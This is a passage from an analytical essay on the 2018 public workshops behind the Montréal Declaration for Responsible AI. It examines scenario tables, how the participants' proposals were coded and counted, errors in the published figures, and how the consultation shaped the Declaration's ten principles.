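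Dilhac and Abrassart are right that this last step added something. It combined separate measures into one programme, gave the job to an existing organisation and widened the subject from cars to mobility in general. But it also reduced the committee with real power, easily the most political of the three proposals, to one topic on a training course. And vigilant residents can do very little about the table's first priority, the risk of an attack on a central system.

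The participants may have thought of the library because they were sitting in one, but it was a reasonable idea. Obvia's *Participation publique dans les projets d'IA et de numérique*, a summary of webinars held in 2025, mentions a project of citizen conversations in public libraries about digital and environmental literacy, with Marie D. Martel as a co-researcher.

### The experts and the thousand jobs

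The second table met during the full day in Montréal. It included nearly ten researchers and experts who worked for a union or on changes in employment, social participation or corporate responsibility. One citizen who had already attended a library workshop joined them.

Their story is about Zéro Carbone Logistique (ZCL), a Montréal company that has become a world leader in sustainable logistics and employs 3,000 people. The company faces fierce price competition, and an audit recommends investing heavily in AI and robots. That could eliminate 1,000 jobs and change another 1,000 so that people work alongside collaborative robots. The managers want to make these changes in a "socially responsible" way.

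Nabila, one of the founders, suggests working with a web giant to create a data-processing subsidiary that could employ many of the 1,000. Jean-Raymond, the union representative, objects that such businesses underpay people to label data for fifteen hours a day, and prefers a cooperative. But the web giant is ready to invest immediately, and ZCL's investors are pressing for the safer deal. Nabila and Jean-Raymond would have liked to ask a public service for advice earlier, but they didn't know whom to approach, and now it's too late.

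On this table's sticky notes, participants asked how to treat employees fairly when a company turns their unwritten know-how into data for the machines, and whether workers could refuse to hand it over. Someone wondered whether productivity gains could pay for the transition if companies avoided tax. Others objected to the talk of "urgency" because people told to adapt at once have no time for democratic debate.

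After a good hour, the participants voted with dots, which were spread almost evenly across the issues, so the group wrote its three priorities partly by merging what it had discussed. The priorities were the concentration of power in large technology companies, a fatalism about technology that replaces informed debate, and the need to define the common good and decide who is responsible for the transition.

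In the afternoon the table produced more than ten proposals. The six that Dilhac and Abrassart print include digital literacy for everyone, faster updating of professional courses, incentives for data cooperatives and a way to steer investment towards responsible AI. The participants also wanted a permanent committee of several ministries, working alongside the premier, and an insurance fund for retraining, modelled on Québec's parental insurance plan.

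The front page is dated 18 February 2020. The interministerial committee is proud to announce four programmes:

1. an insurance fund of 2 billion, paid for by productivity gains from AI
2. an agreement with all colleges and universities to renew their courses faster
3. support for cooperatives of self-employed workers
4. a literacy fund of 10 billion over five years

According to the article, the committee dates from 14 March 2018. The captions in *Rapport des résultats des ateliers de coconstruction de l'hiver* (Voarino, Vézy and colleagues, 2018) show that the workshop was on 13 March, so the participants were imagining a government that acted the next day.

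Dilhac and Abrassart present the committee as a new actor that could connect several existing policies, none of which dealt with AI's social impact. They may be right, but the idea of a committee was almost in the story already. The story ends with two people who can't find a public body to advise them, and one of them has already argued for a cooperative. The insurance fund is a better example of what the experts added.

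The budgets are less convincing. If the figures are in dollars, the literacy fund comes to roughly $1,200 per person in Québec, and the article gives no source for the money. The insurance fund has a source, but the sticky note about tax avoidance had cast doubt on it.

### What differed, and where the format can fail

The experts thought in terms of ministries, funds and existing schemes that Québec could copy, while the citizens thought about a city, its streets and its libraries, and did not estimate any costs. Expertise may not explain all of these differences, because the two tables also had different stories and different amounts of time. A fair test would have given both kinds of table the same story in the same format.

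Repeating a story with new people was useful. Voarino and colleagues quote participants at a table in Québec City who read about ZCL on 6 April. Like the Montréal experts, they wanted a fair distribution of the gains from AI, but they also raised fairness between cities and regions and the role of work in people's identities.

The front page has a weakness: participants who have to announce a launch will tend to pick something pleasant, and a regulator with powers is harder to celebrate than a workshop or an awareness day. This weakness showed at the car table and at one of the tables in Paris, where seven researchers, experts and students discussed the fake video of the president. Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable lists their five proposals, among them an independent body to certify news with a red, yellow or green label, and a bill to guarantee net neutrality. For the front page they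 chose the mildest of the five, a citizens' day for responsible AI.

Time is the most obvious constraint. The car table had about two hours to get from a first reading to a newspaper article, with six proposals in between. At the citizens' assembly on AI described by EPFL (2025), the Swiss technical university, 40 people had four days to write 20 proposals, and they drafted and approved the wording themselves. Organisers can use a café to learn what worries people and collect promising ideas, but not to check whether the ideas would work.

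Asking experts to behave like citizens also does little to reduce their authority. At the ZCL table, one citizen faced nearly ten specialists, and her earlier library workshop can't have made up for that. Dilhac and Abrassart reproduce sticky notes and agreed results but no exchange in which anyone changed their mind or lost an argument, so readers can't tell how much she influenced the outcome.

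The even vote at the same table matters for a similar reason. When issues receive similar numbers of dots, whoever drafts the summary decides which to merge and which to drop, and a confident speaker or a facilitator can easily take over the drafting. A second vote with one dot per person might settle it. If it doesn't, it would be honest to report a tie on the poster.

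## From workshop notes to principles and a report

The posters mattered because the team counted what was on them. In the winter of 2018, participants at 45 tables discussed AI in five sectors: twelve tables on health, eleven on the smart city, nine on education, eight on policing and justice, and five on work. Voarino and colleagues then turned the posters, sticky notes and transcribed remarks into results that the Declaration's writers could use.

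### Coding the discussions

For the analysis they used NVivo, a program for tagging passages of text and collecting those with the same tag. They sorted the issues into twelve groups: governance, social justice, freedoms, changes in society and human skills, privacy, consent, the environment, influence, the sharing of responsibility, stress, system security, and transparency. A remark could go into several groups, so the groups show the range of people's concerns but not how often each came up. Voarino and colleagues acknowledge that this was only one way of sorting the material.

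The proposed measures were easier to count. There were 190, each placed in only one of eleven categories. The total includes only measures that a table had agreed on and written on its poster. Ideas that came up in conversation or on the imaginary front pages influenced the written analysis but were not counted.

All four analysts had also written scenarios, and in describing their method they don't mention anyone else coding the same notes as a check. That's understandable for a small team with a deadline. Still, the people who decided what the answers were about had also helped choose the issues in the scenarios.

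### Which values came first

Each table linked its two or three priority issues to the seven values of the preliminary version. The figures below are the number of tables that gave priority to each value:

| Value | Education (9) | Policing and justice (8) | Work (5) | Health (12) | Smart city (11) | All (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 6 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 29 |
| Autonomy | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 26 |
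| Privacy | 6 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 25 |
| Well-being | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 23 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| Justice | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 23 (printed as 21) |
| Democracy | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 16 |

The sector figures in the justice row add up to 23, but Voarino and colleagues print a total of 21, so either the total or one of the sector figures is wrong. If the sector figures are right, justice ties with well-being for fourth place instead of with knowledge for fifth.

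A difference of two tables matters because the ranking isn't solid to begin with. A "priority" here is quite a weak preference, since a table could attach several values to one issue. The rows therefore add up to 163, or about 3.6 values per table. The experts who discussed the thousand jobs at ZCL attached their three issues to six of the seven values, all but privacy.

The totals also depend on how many tables each sector had. Health had twelve and work had five, so concerns about health counted for more. If every sector had equal weight, responsibility would still come first, at 64%, but justice would rise to second, at 57%, just ahead of autonomy at 56%. That ranking isn't better, because it depends heavily on five work tables, but it suggests that the order of the values after responsibility isn't very reliable.

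For participants at the policing and justice tables, the value of responsibility meant that a human being should answer for a decision. It also covered their concern that an opaque algorithm makes it hard to find out who should. Autonomy meant being free to go against an AI's advice, and to live without using AI at all and not be shut out of society. Most participants in every sector wanted AI to remain a tool and a human to make the final decision.

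### The 190 proposals

Adding up the five sectors gives 49 legal measures, 36 kinds of training and 32 proposals for institutions or officials to oversee AI. It also gives 20 ways of evaluating AI, such as certification, 15 codes of ethics and 13 ways for the public to take part. The other five categories total 25.

Voarino and colleagues write that all the tables agreed on the first three categories, but their figures don't support this. The nine education tables together made only one proposal for an institution, so at least eight of them had none among the measures counted.

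Their other conclusion, that participants wanted the state to take the lead, has better support. Incentives for companies and insurance or contractual schemes together account for only seven of the 190 proposals. But participants had a booklet with examples of possible measures, and it's hard to know how much it influenced them.

The individual proposals are more interesting than the categories. Under one health proposal, doctors would record their own diagnosis before seeing the algorithm's, which would protect their independence and take very little effort. Participants at a table discussing the smart fridge wanted a telephone line for reporting discrimination by connected objects. Another proposal was an urban mobility agency with the acronym MIAOU.

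Some participants went much further. At some tables they suggested nationalising AI, and at one of these they wanted computer scientists to become civil servants. Although the workshops were about "responsible deployment", there was also a call for a moratorium of one or two years on AI in public transport, until the law had caught up.

### Paris, the unions and an online questionnaire

The autumn activities were smaller and partly filled gaps left by the winter scenarios. Besides the table on the faked video, the Paris day had one on the environment and one on work, which Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable also describes step by step.

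In the environment story, Ive and Charles live in a city that shows prices in euros and carbon and sets each resident a target of four tonnes of emissions a year. They do so well that they save enough money for Christmas in Cuba, but a message on their phone warns them that the flight would cancel out all their efforts. The eight people at this table worried most about a machine steering everyone's choices and about rich people buying their way out of the limits.

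The newspaper exercise did not always push people towards good news. The group at the work table discussed software that analyses a law firm's emails, calls and meetings to keep the atmosphere pleasant. The group's front page for October 2025 announced the first employee dismissed because of AI.

Abrassart also discussed AI with trade unionists. The Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities* describes a retreat with the Syndicat de la fonction publique et parapublique du Québec, a public-sector union. About 50 elected officials and employees from different unions considered how AI would transform work, and Abrassart took part alongside the computer scientist Simon Lacoste-Julien.

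People who couldn't or didn't want to attend a workshop could send a written submission or fill in an online questionnaire, with five questions on each of the seven values. Gibert (2018) summarises the answers in *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus*. Only 83 people replied, and several already knew a lot about AI. A very large majority opposed letting an autonomous weapon kill a human being. One respondent objected that if a human could have a good reason to kill somebody, the same reason might apply to an AI.

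### From seven values to ten principles

Gibert kept the draft's seven headings and added the relevant new principles in brackets, which gives the team's own map of the change:

| Value in the draft | What Gibert adds |
|---|---|
| Well-being | Environment, prudence |
| Autonomy | Nothing |
| Justice | Equity, solidarity, diversity |
| Privacy | Intimacy |
| Knowledge | Publicity, prudence |
| Democracy | Publicity, diversity |
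| Responsibility | Prudence |

"Publicity" seems to correspond to the demand, now under the principle of democratic participation, that people be able to understand and examine AI systems. No principle in the final Declaration is called "publicity."

The summary of the final report by Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable explains how issues from the consultation led to new principles. Participants had raised two different concerns under justice, so it became two principles, diversity, which at that stage meant avoiding discrimination, and equity, which means sharing the benefits and reducing inequality. Prudence came from their doubts about whether AI systems were reliable enough to trust. The summary also lists environmental sustainability and a principle of explicability, meaning people should be able to understand an algorithm's decision and respond to it.

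The writers put explicability under democratic participation instead of giving it its own heading. That principle requires decisions that affect someone's life to be justifiable in language that person can understand. Solidarity did become a principle, although the summary doesn't trace it to the workshops. It could have done so fairly easily, since participants in every sector wanted to keep good human relationships between professionals and the people they serve, which is most of what the solidarity principle protects.

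The number of tables that prioritized a value did not determine whether it survived as a principle. Knowledge was a priority for 21 tables and democracy for 16, yet democracy kept its own principle and knowledge did not. Much of what knowledge covered moved to other principles, with digital literacy now under autonomy and open research under democratic participation.

According to the final report, the Declaration's writers relied on their understanding of what the public expected, and tried to cover the priority issues, balance the values and keep the whole text coherent. They had no formula (or "algorithm") for choosing the principles, and the Declaration isn't a simple record of what people said in the workshops. The team says that the committees behind the policy recommendations stayed faithful to the workshops' proposals.

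That's a reasonable way to write a declaration, and probably better than listing the most popular values. The drawback is that outsiders can repeat the workshops and the counting but not the last step, which settled the text.

Outsiders can still compare the results with the 62 requirements. Some of the matches are close, though the writers might have had the same ideas anyway:

- At a policing and justice workshop, participants were ready to add "agency" as a principle because an algorithm treats people as if they could never change. The Declaration says that AI must not fix people's identities on the basis of their past activities, and names justice as one of the areas where this matters most.
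- One participant asked why anyone should expect more transparency from an algorithm than from a judge. Under the Declaration, the justification for an AI's decision should resemble what people would demand of a human making the same kind of decision.
- Several tables wanted open code for AI in the courts, or even in the whole public sector, while others noticed that transparency could help hackers. The Declaration opens the code of public decision algorithms to everyone, except where misuse would probably be seriously dangerous.

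Other requirements draw less on the workshops. None of the eighteen winter scenarios was about weapons, so the rule that only humans may decide to kill is more closely tied to the questionnaire, in which the team itself had raised the subject.

The sustainability principle is an even clearer case. The environment is one of the twelve groups of issues, but Voarino and colleagues give it only one sentence and one quotation, from someone who complained that people were forgetting to talk about it. The Paris table discussed using AI to reduce consumers' emissions, whereas the principle mostly concerns the damage done by AI's own equipment, including energy use, electronic waste and mining. A participant and at least one questionnaire respondent had mentioned AI's footprint, but the detail must have come largely from the writers and the experts they consulted. It was a good addition, but it isn't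 a strong example of citizens shaping the text.

The final text even seems to differ from what some participants wanted on responsibility, the value that the most tables put first. In the health discussions, some wanted a designated person to be legally responsible, so that someone would always answer for mistakes. The Declaration says that if a reliable system causes harm in normal use, it isn't reasonable to blame the people who developed or used it. The two positions are compatible if the participants only had negligence in mind, but a patient harmed by a reliable system might still wonder who is responsible.

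### Who took part

The final report gives the number of participants as more than 500, but its chart of men and women covers only 227 people. The chart most likely includes only those who filled in a form, since the captions of other charts refer to "respondents".

A rough calculation makes the larger figure plausible. Forty-five tables of six to ten people would seat 270 to 450. The 26 people in Paris, the looser student-run cafés and the expert round tables could bring the total above 500. If it did, the profile of participants describes fewer than half of them, and those who filled in forms may well differ from the rest.

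According to the report, most participants were aged 19 to 34 and had education beyond secondary school. This isn't surprising, because the team recruited partly through university faculties and research centres. The results are therefore decent evidence of what educated young adults in Québec thought about AI after reading a story about it, but much weaker evidence of what Quebecers in general thought.

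In a discussion of an AI carer, one participant was bothered that nobody had asked the grandmother what she wanted. The workshops also raise the question of whether the people affected were asked what they wanted.

The reported number of workshops also varies. The report gives it as about fifteen in three months in one place, about fifteen between February and October in another, and "more than 10" in a third. One passage refers to two full days and then names three venues. These discrepancies probably come from counting different kinds of event, and they don't affect the 45 tables. The team could have prevented them with one complete list of events, dates and attendance.

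### Did the scenarios produce the priorities?

The sector figures suggest that they may have. Nine of the twelve health tables prioritized privacy, and the writers' example of an issue for the digital twins story was data confidentiality. All five work tables chose justice after reading stories about redundancies or about AI that scores job interviews. Seven of the eleven smart city tables, several of which had read about a fight over public space, prioritized democracy, but only one health table did.

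This is an inference from the published figures, and the scenarios may not have caused the pattern. Health data is sensitive and redundancies raise questions of fairness, so people might have chosen the same values without a scenario. Nobody can separate the two explanations, because there was no comparison group. The team could easily have created one by giving a few tables the sector and the seven values but no scenario.

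The seven values probably also influenced the results. Participants had to connect their issues to a list that the drafters had written, so each value was very likely to receive some support. At least sixteen tables endorsed each value, but this is therefore weak evidence that these were the right seven.

Voarino and colleagues partly concede the point in their conclusion. They write that the scenarios staged risks identified in advance, which echoed the draft's principles, and that readers should therefore make some allowance for the scepticism about AI in the results. That's fair, but the argument applies as much to the choice of priorities as to the scepticism.

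The best evidence on the other side is what participants added. The group that discussed driverless cars proposed security as a new principle, which became one of the twelve groups of issues. Even this idea came partly from the story, in which a character secretly changes a car's settings. Agency is a stronger example, and so is the complaint about the environment, because that participant was objecting to the agenda itself.

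So the scenarios probably affected how often each value came up, but they didn't control everything people said. The percentages therefore deserve much more suspicion than the unexpected ideas, which is a slight weakness in a report that presents its results with so many charts.

### Objections to the consultation

While the project was under way, members of the public and interested organisations asked who was writing the Declaration, what it could change and whether there were already too many manifestos on AI ethics. Others doubted that public institutions were able or willing to regulate such lucrative technology.

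The team replied that none of these was a bad question and promised to be open about its process. It accepted that past experience gave people reasons to distrust new technologies and their promoters. But it asked the critics not to undermine every attempt to steer AI, and to support public deliberation by taking part in it.

The reply's promise of openness was more convincing than its invitation to take part. Without the published sector figures, nobody could have found the error in the justice row or questioned the claim that all the tables agreed. The invitation does nothing for people who never heard about a workshop or had no free afternoon to attend one. Raso's later question about who was in the room partly concerns them, and the participant charts make it harder to dismiss.

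The team knew that governments often forget reports as soon as they are published. It wanted lawmakers and regulators to take up the debate, and a permanent body to keep revising the Declaration as AI changed.

### What happened to the method

The Declaration has changed less than the team expected. Its website still presents the ten principles of 2018, now in ten languages, and organisations and individuals can still sign them. The site also lists an activity report for 2018 to 2022, so work continued for several years after the launch. But the team had described the text as open to revision because major innovations in AI were arriving every two to five years, and the release of general-purpose chatbots would have been an obvious occasion to revise it.

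The workshop format has transferred better to later projects. Algora Lab's later guide serves at least part of the purpose of the facilitation kit that the team had promised. The City of Montréal's workshops on 2050 used the foresight half of the method, though they had nothing to do with writing principles for AI. Public libraries have also continued to host this kind of work, through the citizen conversations that Obvia mentions.
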